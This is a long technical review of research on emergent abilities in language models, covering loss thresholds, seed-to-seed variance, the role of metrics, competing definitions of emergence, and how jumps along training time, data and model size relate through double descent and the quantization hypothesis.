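In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually.

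Two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, showed the same turning point on MMLU and C-Eval. The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that always chooses A with certainty scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, which averages 1.5 if A is right a quarter of the time. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 doesn't show any ability to answer them. The measured Brier score fell smoothly before the turning point, but it hadn't yet dropped below 0.75.

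Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to four BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had found that Brier scores changed smoothly with model size. Because the scores are so low, Du and colleagues infer that they were divided by the number of answer options. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing.

The evidence for a general threshold is limited, because the roughly 200 checkpoints come from three training runs and each curve follows one network through time. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, on up to 500 billion tokens. These models test the effect of scale better because each final point is a separate run, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks with a threshold. So the experiments show three abrupt changes during training at about the same loss, and the link to model size is that larger models usually reach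 a lower loss.

The pretraining loss isn't a control parameter either, because nobody sets it from outside. Like the test scores plotted against it, it is a measured result of training. Its value also depends on the text and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so a threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to models trained on a different corpus. Du and colleagues checked the general relation between loss and scores in two other model families, but they couldn't use either one to test the threshold, because the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU and the LLaMA developers had released no checkpoints.

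*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), a small-scale study, gives some independent evidence that abilities appear at a particular pretraining loss. It trained transformers of several sizes to recall and continue sequences that had appeared earlier in the input. Larger models acquired each ability after fewer examples, but nearly all the models acquired a given ability at about the same loss (0.065 for one ability). In one comparison, the smallest model acquired the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

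### What a metric can settle

Raising the per-token probability p to the tenth power can make a curve steeper, but it can't create or remove a non-analytic point, because both the operation and its inverse are smooth. The exact-match score therefore has a true kink at a given model size if and only if p does. Schaeffer and colleagues removed a reason to believe in a transition but did not show that there isn't one. A loss curve that looks smooth doesn't show that either, since a plot of a magnet's free energy also looks smooth at the critical temperature.

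Du and colleagues define an emergent ability as one for which performance above chance is exactly zero until the loss reaches a threshold, and positive below it. Such a function is non-analytic at the threshold, like the magnetization of an infinite magnet, but a benchmark can't establish that performance above chance is exactly zero. The random error in an MMLU score near 25% is about 0.4 percentage points, with 14,042 questions, and for C-Eval, with 1,346 questions, it is about 1.2 points. A model could improve by a few tenths of a point before the threshold and the random error would hide it, so a curve that bends quickly but smoothly fits the data as well as one with a kink.

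Neither side has a second quantity that could be taken to infinity to sharpen the change. Model size is already on the horizontal axis, so a finite-size test would need to vary something else, such as the number of subskills a task requires.

### Hundreds of seeds at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) question an assumption that both sides share, that one run can represent a model size. They trained small transformers either to count from one given number to another or to add two long numbers, writing the answer backwards with hints that mark each digit's position. They then tested the counting networks, trained on lengths up to 30, at length 60, and the addition networks, trained on lengths up to 35, at length 40.

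The experiments used 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition, varying width and depth separately. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of networks that handled the longer sequences well and one of networks that handled them badly. For addition, average accuracy and the share of networks that exceeded 20% accuracy both rose gradually with size. But the most common result jumped abruptly, because it switched clusters once successes outnumbered failures.

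Variation between random seeds can make a gradual trend look like a breakthrough. Suppose networks of four increasing sizes have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, and someone trains one network at each size. There is a 54% chance that the networks fail up to some size and succeed at every larger one, a 39% chance that a larger network fails after a smaller one succeeds, and an 8% chance that all four succeed or all four fail. Anyone who publishes the first pattern will report a threshold, but another seed could have put it at a different size. Zhao and colleagues found that scaling curves on the counting task jumped for some seeds and rose steadily for others, even with the same training data and settings.

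They selected these examples partly by breakthroughness, a score that the BIG-Bench project introduced. When performance rises with model size, the score is the total improvement divided by a typical step between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared step). Berti and colleagues criticize how Schaeffer and colleagues used a score of this kind. If four models reach 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10 and the score is 85/10, or 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. If the first three models had reached 5%, 6% and 7%, the score would be 85, so it depends heavily on how flat the curve is before the jump. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with high breakthroughness remained emergent.

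Making a network larger doesn't always make it more likely to succeed. As the counting networks got wider at a fixed depth, their average accuracy first fell and then rose. Average accuracy among the successful networks improved throughout, so the overall average fell at first because a smaller share of networks succeeded.

### Two peaks in the loss

Exact-match accuracy could show two clusters even if the networks formed one broad group. If the log-odds of a correct answer across seeds followed a single bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, about 23% of the networks would have a probability of success above 0.9, another 23% would be below 0.1, and only 11% would fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

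Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous metric, the highest token loss in each test sequence, averaged over all sequences. The two clusters remained, most clearly for addition. This is better evidence than the accuracy, because the loss keeps growing as a network gets worse and so spreads out the poor results. Under the single bell curve above, the losses would have one peak near zero and a long tail. The evidence is weaker for counting, where the failing cluster was a wide bump on the tail of the distribution.

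The split into two clusters appeared suddenly. For addition, no network succeeded at the smallest sizes, but a separate group of successful ones formed as soon as the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most networks succeeded only at larger sizes, so a study with one run per size would overestimate that minimum.

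"Suddenly" here means between neighbouring points on a coarse grid, since a network can't have two and a half layers. Also, even if none of 200 seeds succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The strongest evidence for a hard limit comes from a check on the counting task. One-layer networks were nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but they failed on longer sequences at every width that Zhao and colleagues tried.

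### Reinitialized language models

No laboratory can train a large language model hundreds of times, so Zhao and colleagues approximated repeated training with two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. For the smaller model, they did this 80 times for each mixture, with new random weights each time.

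| MMLU share of the training data | Smaller model, 80 reinitializations |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or above |

An accuracy near 0% is worse than guessing and means the model wasn't answering with one of the four letters. Much of the jump therefore comes from learning the exam's format. At a share of 10%, the loss on MMLU also had more than one peak. A statistical test comparing the results with the best-fitting single-peaked distribution gave a p-value below 0.001. The same models' ordinary training loss had one smooth peak, so a researcher who monitored only that would have seen nothing unusual.

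The larger model consistently did at least as well as guessing at a share of 10%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to scale, but they trained the larger model for five passes over the data and the smaller one for only two. Some of the smaller models might have learned the format with more training. The paper is also unclear about how many runs the larger model had: the main text gives 80 for each mixture, and an appendix gives 20. Because all the copies share most of their pretrained weights, they may differ less than models trained from scratch would.

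A third experiment trained networks from scratch to turn English sentences into questions, using 80 seeds for each setting. The training examples fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, most three-layer networks got around 70% right, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks got 100%, and some got 0%. The larger networks were more consistent, but the seed still influenced which rule they learned.

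### Two peaks and two phases

A first-order transition would also produce two clusters near a boundary, but several features of these results fit that explanation poorly. In such a transition, the range in which two phases coexist should narrow quickly as the system grows. In the addition experiment, both clusters persisted up to the largest networks, with 12 heads or 12 layers, and the share of successes changed gradually over a sixfold range of width.

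The runs are also not in equilibrium. Zhao and colleagues trained the addition networks for at most 30,000 steps and the counting networks for at most 10,000, until performance on the familiar lengths had converged. Performance on longer lengths may not have converged by then. Each starting point may lead to one solution or the other, as in the race between memorizing Markov chains and forming an induction head. In that case the share of successes measures how often training finds each solution, not which one the network would settle in if it could move freely between them.

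The Qwen experiments offer a better test, because the share of MMLU questions is a real control parameter. An experimenter could take models from the successful cluster at 10%, continue training them at 5%, and check whether they lose the ability. If they kept it, even after a much longer run, at a share where models trained from scratch almost always fail, that would show hysteresis. Repeating the sweep with several model sizes would show whether the range with two clusters narrows as models grow, which can't be determined from two sizes trained for different lengths.

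Even without coexistence, the experiments make the 2022 definition hard to apply. If one seed in ten succeeds at some size, there is no single answer to whether models of that size have the ability.

### Jumps on the calendar

Reports of AI progress often plot scores against release dates, and a jump in such a plot is another kind of discontinuity. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of environments that people can solve completely, came out in March 2026. In the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation gave the best score at release as 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

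The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose much more steadily than the ARC-AGI-3 score. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best score on the index has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly 6 points over the months in which the ARC-AGI-3 score went from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds. Like a language model's total loss, such an index can change smoothly even when its components jump at different times.

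Whether the rise looks sudden also depends on the scale of measurement. In July the Foundation had scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. Converted to odds (each score divided by its distance from 100%), the three scores grew about threefold a month both before and after July. That steady growth looks like a sudden takeoff when plotted as percentages. Three points can't establish a law, but they show that the shape of a percentage curve is weak evidence that an ability appeared suddenly.

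Neither series plots scores against scale. The successive leaders come from different companies, which changed the architecture, the data, the training methods and the amount of computation together, so nobody knows how much of any gain came from size. Tracking the best score to date also leaves out every larger or newer model that did worse. The software around the model affects the score too. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a setup that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

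The model size at which an ability first appears also changes over time. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU because it was trained on more text, with better filtering. To measure how ARC-AGI-3 scores change with model size, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, using several seeds for each size, and run them all with the same software.

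## What people mean by emergence

In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large ones have, but "emergence" has other meanings too. According to Berti and colleagues, the philosopher George Henry Lewes coined "emergent" in 1877, and the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different* made the idea widely known. With several meanings in use, two researchers can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether an ability is emergent. In *Position*, a paper that examines common claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) found at least four meanings in that field alone. Two of them are opposites, since some writers call an ability emergent because nobody trained the model for it, and others because the model learned it from its pretraining data. Rogers and Luccioni suggest calling the second kind "learned".

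### A sudden rise and a failed forecast

Emergence most often means a sudden rise in ability with scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly once model size or compute crosses a threshold, although it also reports the objection that the jumps come from the choice of metric. Abilities would not be emergent in this sense if models of intermediate size showed gradual improvement. Rogers and Luccioni expect this for models between the commonly used sizes of 13, 70 and 150 billion weights.

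Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang (2025) used models from a public leaderboard, 1,186 on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their statistics allowed for differences in architecture but the models also differed in training data and methods. If each family of models jumped at a different size, the average over all of them would still rise gradually.

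Wei and colleagues also required that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models. This condition is separate from suddenness because a sudden rise can be predictable. If accuracy per token climbs steadily with scale, researchers can calculate in advance where the score on ten-token answers will rise sharply. The natural test of predictability is to publish a forecast before training the larger model.

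A forecast of a large model's accuracy from the accuracy of smaller ones depends on how the forecaster extrapolates. On three-digit addition, Berti and colleagues report accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If accuracy is plotted against the number of weights, a straight line through the first two points predicts an impossible 170% for the third. If it is plotted against the logarithm of the number of weights, the line predicts about 32%.

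| What the forecaster plots | Forecast at 175 billion weights |
|---|---|
| Accuracy against number of weights | 170%, which is impossible |
| Accuracy against the logarithm of the number of weights | 32% |
| Log-odds of a correct answer against the logarithm of the number of weights | 99% |
| Measured accuracy | 80% |

One forecasting method's prediction is far too low and another's is too high, and nothing about the models gives a reason to prefer either method. An ability can therefore stop being emergent in this sense when somebody finds a better forecasting method.

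Wei argued in 2023 that some results can be extrapolated from models a thousand times smaller, while others can't be extrapolated even from models half the size, and that this difference needs explaining. Rogers and Luccioni reply that the comparison is uneven. The thousandfold figure comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers knew the target evaluation in advance and had worked to make scaling predictable. The twofold figure comes from BIG-Bench tasks that nobody had planned for.

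Others use "emergence" for a sudden change within one training run, such as grokking. Closely spaced checkpoints, plotted on a linear time axis, can show whether the change was sudden without any comparison between model sizes.

### An ability nobody trained for

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues called GPT-3's few-shot performance emergent because nobody had specifically trained the model for it or expected it. Rogers and Luccioni point out that "not trained for" can mean two things. Either the training data contained nothing the model could have learned the ability from, or it contained relevant examples that the developers didn't know about. ChatGPT's chess playing is an example of the second. The model produces plausible moves, though many are illegal, and the web has many chess transcripts it could have learned from.

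To confirm the first reading, someone would have to show that the training data held no relevant evidence. Rogers and Luccioni argue that no method exists for doing this, even for models whose data is public. Searching for exact copies of the test questions isn't enough, because a "new" question can closely resemble an old one. They cite a study of three question-answering benchmarks in which about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without any material related to an ability and see whether the ability still appears, but someone would have to decide what counts as related.

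### More is different

Anderson argued that the laws that govern particles aren't enough to work out how large collections of them behave, and that at each level of complexity, new properties appear that need their own research. In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied this idea to AI. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from an increase in scale, even a gradual one, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes.

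The review *Emergence* follows Anderson in defining an emergent property as one that the whole system has and its parts lack. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, but a gold atom is not. The review distinguishes emergence from sudden jumps, because either can occur without the other. When water boils, its density jumps, but liquid and vapour differ only in degree. Some magnetic materials and metals, by contrast, acquire new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool.

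This meaning is hard to test in a neural network because it is unclear what the parts are. If the parts are neurons, translating French passes the test because no single neuron can do it, but so does nearly everything else a network does. *Emergence* suggests instead comparing the system with one whose parts are in random states. A network with random weights can't translate either, so almost every learned ability passes this test too. Rogers and Luccioni similarly think that the philosophical idea of emergence fits large language models, but fits a small network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative equally well. A stricter view, which *Emergence* attributes to Kivelson and Kivelson, defines emergent properties only in the thermodynamic limit, so no finite network has any.

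### New variables

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that an accuracy curve can't establish emergence, whether it is smooth or steep. They want to keep the term for its meaning in complex-systems research, where a system shows emergence when it reorganizes so that fewer variables are enough to predict its behaviour. Replacing many details with a few summary variables is called coarse-graining. For example, tracking a fluid molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of every particle, but fluid dynamics uses only bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once the bulk quantities are known, facts about single molecules don't improve the prediction.

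The magnet with equal interactions is an exact example of screening off. With 100 spins it has about 10³⁰ possible arrangements, but its energy depends only on the magnetization, which has 101 possible values. If randomly chosen spins flip one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the energy, the current magnetization is enough to calculate the probabilities of its next value. This is true both above and below Tc, so a good coarse-grained description doesn't require a jump. It is also true for spins that don't interact, where nothing collective happens. So it matters that Krakauer and colleagues ask for a *new* description, one that becomes possible only after the system has changed.

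A jump isn't sufficient for emergence either. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that does nothing useful until its final control loop is added. Its performance then rises abruptly, but nobody would call the result emergent.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require stronger evidence for emergence in language models than in magnets. In a magnet, simple parts follow the same rule and their interactions produce the order, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. In a language model, training adjusts each weight individually to fit a vast body of text, a process they call "knowledge-in". An impressive ability might then consist of many details copied from the text, with no compact description inside the network. Evidence for emergence therefore has to come from inside the network as well as from its outputs. They also doubt that scale can play the role of temperature, because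 temperature is one number, while "scale" refers to billions of interdependent weights, the text that shaped them, or both.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding generic components produces a new organization that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, produces one.
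- Compression: the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system finds new building blocks for encoding regularities.
- Generalization: abilities gained on one task help with different tasks.

They reject double descent as evidence because ordinary linear regression shows it too. They are more persuaded by work in preparation by Guth and Ménard, in which the peak of double descent coincides with a change in how an image network encodes features. The distribution of its weights or features changes from exponential to scale-free, which resembles a phase transition with a new internal structure underlying it.

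OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, is a closer case. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, which Krakauer and colleagues regard as a possible example of emergence through compression, without a change of scale. But a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compact than it first seemed. Krakauer and colleagues also think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on the representation to predict legal moves.

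They require "at least some" of five conditions without saying how many, and they don't specify how small a description must be or how well it must predict. Berti and colleagues turn the idea into three tests that are more practical: whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights. The last test is the hardest to pass, because a circuit that screened off the weights would predict the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Nobody has applied these tests to most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue.

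Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving a wide range of problems with a few adaptable ideas. A calculator has many capabilities but can't draw analogies between them. They consider emergent intelligence unproven in language models. That conclusion assumes that relying on few ideas is essential to intelligence, so someone who judges intelligence by results alone would not accept it.

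### Abilities that nobody can derive

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues that the abilities deep networks acquire in training are emergent whatever the shape of their scaling curves. Each neuron does simple arithmetic, but the network as a whole is nonlinear and extremely sensitive to small changes. He cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have as much effect as choosing all of them again. He argues that nobody can work out a network's abilities from a description of its neurons, and that the only way to discover them is to train it. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau used "weakly emergent" for properties that can be derived only by simulating the system step by step, and Havlík suggests that trained networks have properties of this kind.

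He finds definitions based on scaling curves too superficial. If laboratories had only trained large models, nobody would have seen that small ones lack some abilities. Those abilities would still exist and have the same causes, but nobody could apply the 2022 definition to them.

Havlík also answers the claim that emergent abilities are only in-context learning. Sheng Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks and found that, without solved examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two. Havlík replies that neurons process examples and questions in the same way, so an ability belongs to the whole model and can't be credited to the prompt. He is right that the model performs the tasks, but the Lu team's result still matters for counting abilities, because many separate jumps could come from one improvement in using examples.

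Sensitivity supports Havlík's main claim less than he suggests. Two networks with different starting weights can end up with very different weights and nearly the same loss, so a network's abilities may be predictable even if its weights aren't. Some networks can also be solved without simulation; the two-layer chain, for example, has a formula for its entire learning curve. Nobody has shown that large networks can't be solved without simulation too. And because his argument covers deep networks in general, it gives no way to tell which abilities of a language model deserve special attention.

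Havlík and Krakauer's team agree that a jump is not what makes an ability emergent, but their criteria can give opposite answers. A network that relied on a huge, tangled set of special-case rules would meet Havlík's criterion, because nobody could derive its behaviour from its neurons. It would not meet the criterion of Krakauer's team, which requires a compact description.

### Three abilities compared

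| Ability | Sudden rise with scale | Nobody trained for it | Sudden change within training | New coarse-grained variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition in large language models | Yes under exact-match scoring, with large gaps between sizes | Not a specific goal, but ordinary text contains sums | The scores by size can't show this | The scores can't show this |
| Clock addition after grokking | Not part of the claim, since one size is enough | No, training consisted of these sums | Yes | A strong candidate |
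| Board representation in OthelloGPT | No, the claim involves no scaling | Yes, training used only moves | Not part of the claim | A disputed candidate |

Clock addition is a strong candidate for emergence in the sense of a new internal description, because the trigonometric identities that the network uses, such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, give a short rule for what it does. But the network was trained to do this addition, so it is not emergent in the sense of an ability that nobody trained for. Three-digit addition, a standard example of emergence in 2022, has the weakest evidence for a new internal description.

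### Different precautions

An ability that rises suddenly may appear between two safety tests. If a developer tests a model after every tenfold increase in compute, and a dangerous ability goes from absent to reliable over a threefold increase, the developer may never see the ability while it is still weak. Testing after smaller increases would address this.

Smaller steps don't help much if the developer doesn't know which ability to look for. When forecasts fail, the larger model needs broad testing, and safeguards have to be in place before the results are known. The training loss may not give enough warning. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady and colleagues (2025), in whose work two models had the same perplexity, a measure based on the loss, but very different abilities once the data changed.

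The two readings call for different responses to abilities that nobody trained for. If a model learned something dangerous from data that its developers overlooked, they can search for that data and remove it, but filtering won't prevent an ability that can arise without any such data. Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence that language models have abilities of this second kind. But without a reliable way to trace an ability to its sources, developers can't be sure that filtering has worked.

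A gradual qualitative change is easy to miss because no single test result looks alarming, so the developer has to decide in advance what level of ability would trigger a response.

Emergence, as Krakauer and colleagues use the term, could make a model safer. They see simple, high-level descriptions as tools for control and design. If a few internal variables govern a dangerous ability, engineers can monitor those variables or try to change them. This would be much harder if the ability were spread over thousands of special-case rules.

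## When a jump along one axis implies a jump along another

Safety tests usually cover only one axis, such as training time (checkpoints from a single run) or scale (finished models of several sizes). A developer who finds a jump along that axis then has to decide what it implies for the others. In a few cases, theory or experiments connect two axes firmly enough to show what a jump along one implies for the other.

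### One peak that three axes cross

The best-understood link is double descent, which the linear-attention model showed as its training set grew. It also appears as a model grows, when the error on new data falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named the pattern and placed the peak at the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough weights to fit its training data exactly. They trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, varying the number of fixed random features and giving each feature one trainable weight. The error peaked at 10,000 features, where only one setting of the weights fits the data and those weights tend to be very large. A bigger model has many settings that fit, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest weights.

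Linear regression shows why changing the amount of data crosses the same peak as changing the number of weights. Suppose there are d weights, n random examples and label noise with a variance of 1. For large n and d, the noise adds about d/(n − d) to the error on new data when n is larger than d, and n/(d − n) when n is smaller. With 1,000 examples, the added error is 1 for 500 weights, 9 for 900, 10 for 1,100 and 1 for 2,000. Fixing d at 1,000 and using 500, 900, 1,100 and 2,000 examples gives the same four values. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, a 2019 paper, fixes d and varies n.

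Training time matters too, because a model needs time to reach an exact fit. Near the threshold, the training loss is almost flat in some directions, and noise eventually pushes the weights a long way along them. A direction with a curvature of 0.0001 adds 10,000 times as much error in the end as one with a curvature of 1, but gradient descent moves slowly along it. After 100 units of time (steps multiplied by learning rate), the two directions add about equal amounts, so stopping early hides the peak. Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, calculated the errors throughout training for a random-feature model in the limit of large size, so one exact theory covers all three axes.

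Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended the idea to ordinary deep networks. They defined a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. Widening the network or training it longer raises this number. They proposed that test error peaks when this number is close to the actual number of training examples.

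This makes specific predictions, which mostly agree with their experiments. When large image classifiers were trained with some wrong labels, their test error fell, rose to a peak, and then fell again as training continued. For medium-sized classifiers, which could barely fit the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose. Small ones kept improving. Transformers trained to translate German also did worse at some sizes with 18,000 sentences than with 4,000. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found the same connection between width and training time in another set of image classifiers, where only networks with a base width above 15 had a second descent within 4,000 epochs.

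The prediction suggests where to look for a peak but doesn't guarantee a visible one. Without wrong labels, Nakkiran and colleagues often saw only a plateau. They also had no principled way to choose the training error threshold or determine the width of the critical region. Peaks over training time may have a separate cause, since a network of any size that learns some features much later than others could get worse and then better. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) uses linear models to investigate the origin of the peak over training time.

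The link between axes holds whether or not the threshold is a true phase transition. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) argues that the threshold is a true phase transition for linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent without weight decay. In their conference talk *Statistical Mechanics of Double Descent in Deep Learning*, Li and Goldenfeld reported data collapse and critical exponents for linear regression. Weight decay smooths the peak, but it still appears along both width and data.

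*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the peak generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models, and suggests early stopping and stochastic gradient descent as possible reasons. Another possible reason is that these models have far too few weights to reach the threshold, where a model can fit its training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues expect an exact fit to need at least one weight per example for each output, but a language model typically trains on about 20 tokens per weight and has tens of thousands of possible outputs.

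### Steps and samples in a single pass

When a network sees each example only once, every training step also adds data. With batches of 256, a checkpoint at step 10,000 is the same network as one trained from the start on 2.56 million examples, so a jump in performance at that step is also a jump as a function of the amount of data. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes jumps of this kind, in which performance stays poor on both training and test data for a long time, then suddenly improves on both at once. In grokking, by contrast, the network trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset, so the amount of data stays the same when performance jumps.

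The equivalence holds only if the settings don't depend on the run's planned length. Many developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training, so a checkpoint a tenth of the way through a long run was trained at a higher learning rate than a finished run a tenth as long.

A jump at step 10,000 in a run with batch size 256 doesn't show whether the network needed more data or more updates. Doubling the batch size would help distinguish these explanations. If the number of updates matters, the jump should stay at step 10,000, after 5.12 million examples. If the number of examples matters, it should move to step 5,000.

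### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) link the axes through the quantization hypothesis in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each either learned or not. In their model, the network learns the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

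If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that use it, the loss after the network has learned n skills is proportional to the total frequency of the skills still missing, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. The table gives an example with α = 1, assuming that each skill takes up 1,000 weights and that the network needs 100 examples that use a skill to learn it. The loss is 1 before the network learns any skills and 0 once it has learned them all.

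| Skills learned | Remaining loss | Weights needed | Examples needed | Share of remaining loss that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1,000 | 160 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 100,000 | 1.6 million | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 1 million | 160 million | 0.1% |

The network learns each skill in a single jump, but the jumps become too small to see in the total loss. Multiplying the number of weights by ten, or the number of examples by a hundred, divides the loss by about ten. Both curves look like straight lines on logarithmic axes.

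In this model, a jump along one axis implies a jump along the others, because the network learns the same skill next whether a developer adds weights, data or training steps. This holds only when the added resource is the one in short supply. For example, a network with 100,000 weights and 16,000 examples learns only about ten skills, and adding weights doesn't increase that number. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this idea to derive a joint law for model size and data, assuming that repeated passes over the same text don't create new rare skills.

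Michaud and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to compute whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Networks learned each task when their width or the amount of training data exceeded a rough threshold. They learned the tasks approximately in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

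The evidence from language models was weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell across several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens of the second kind depend on many skills at once. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that without runs on several seeds, some of the sharp drops could be noise.

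They also grouped tokens by the similarity of their gradients and measured how the group sizes fell off. The slope was −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more, compared with the predicted −1.08. That range includes the prediction, but it also allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so the test could hardly have failed. Halving the loss takes about 5 times as many weights if α is 0.44 and about 30 million times as many if α is 0.04.

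### Newer tests and rival accounts

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 odd-or-even tasks of two bits each. The loss on each task collapsed at its own time, and the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical fall for one task. The network generally learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

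They then made tasks that combine two parts, one shared with other tasks and one private. The answer is 0 if both parts are 1, and otherwise it is 1. A network that has learned only the private part can predict the answer when that part is 0 but is at chance when it is 1. Its average loss should therefore be half a bit, and the loss on one task did plateau near that level before the network learned the shared part.

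How often a skill comes up isn't enough to predict when a network learns it, because some skills are easier to learn once others are in place. Minniti and colleagues varied how often a combined task appeared in the training data relative to its simpler component. When the combined task appeared 1.1 times as often, the network learned the component first. When it appeared 5 times as often, the network mostly learned the combined task first. The order of jumps can therefore change with the data even when the tasks stay the same, which undermines the single fixed sequence in the original hypothesis. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the hypothesis typically treats skills as independent contributions that add up.

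Minniti and colleagues also recovered 13 candidate skills from a small transformer that learned to write numbers in words. They have not tested the approach on natural language or large language models, and they say it is unclear whether it extends to complex skills that develop gradually.

Other models produce similar scaling laws without the same jumps. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps discrete skills but gets different exponents for training time depending on how quickly one skill follows another. With the frequencies in the table above, the loss would fall as 1/steps if the number of learned skills grew in proportion to steps, and as 1/√steps if it grew as the square root of steps. A power law in the total loss is therefore compatible with discrete skills but little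 evidence for them.

### From a drop in one run to a threshold in size

The quantization hypothesis implies that a skill a network learns suddenly during training will also appear suddenly at some model size. A wider version of the two-layer chain is a counterexample. It has m units side by side, each starting with an output of 10⁻¹², and its output is their sum. This sum follows the same equation as before but starts m times higher, so the jump comes earlier in training for wider networks.

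| Width | Time to reach half the target | Output at time 9.2 | Output at time 11.5 | Output at time 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |

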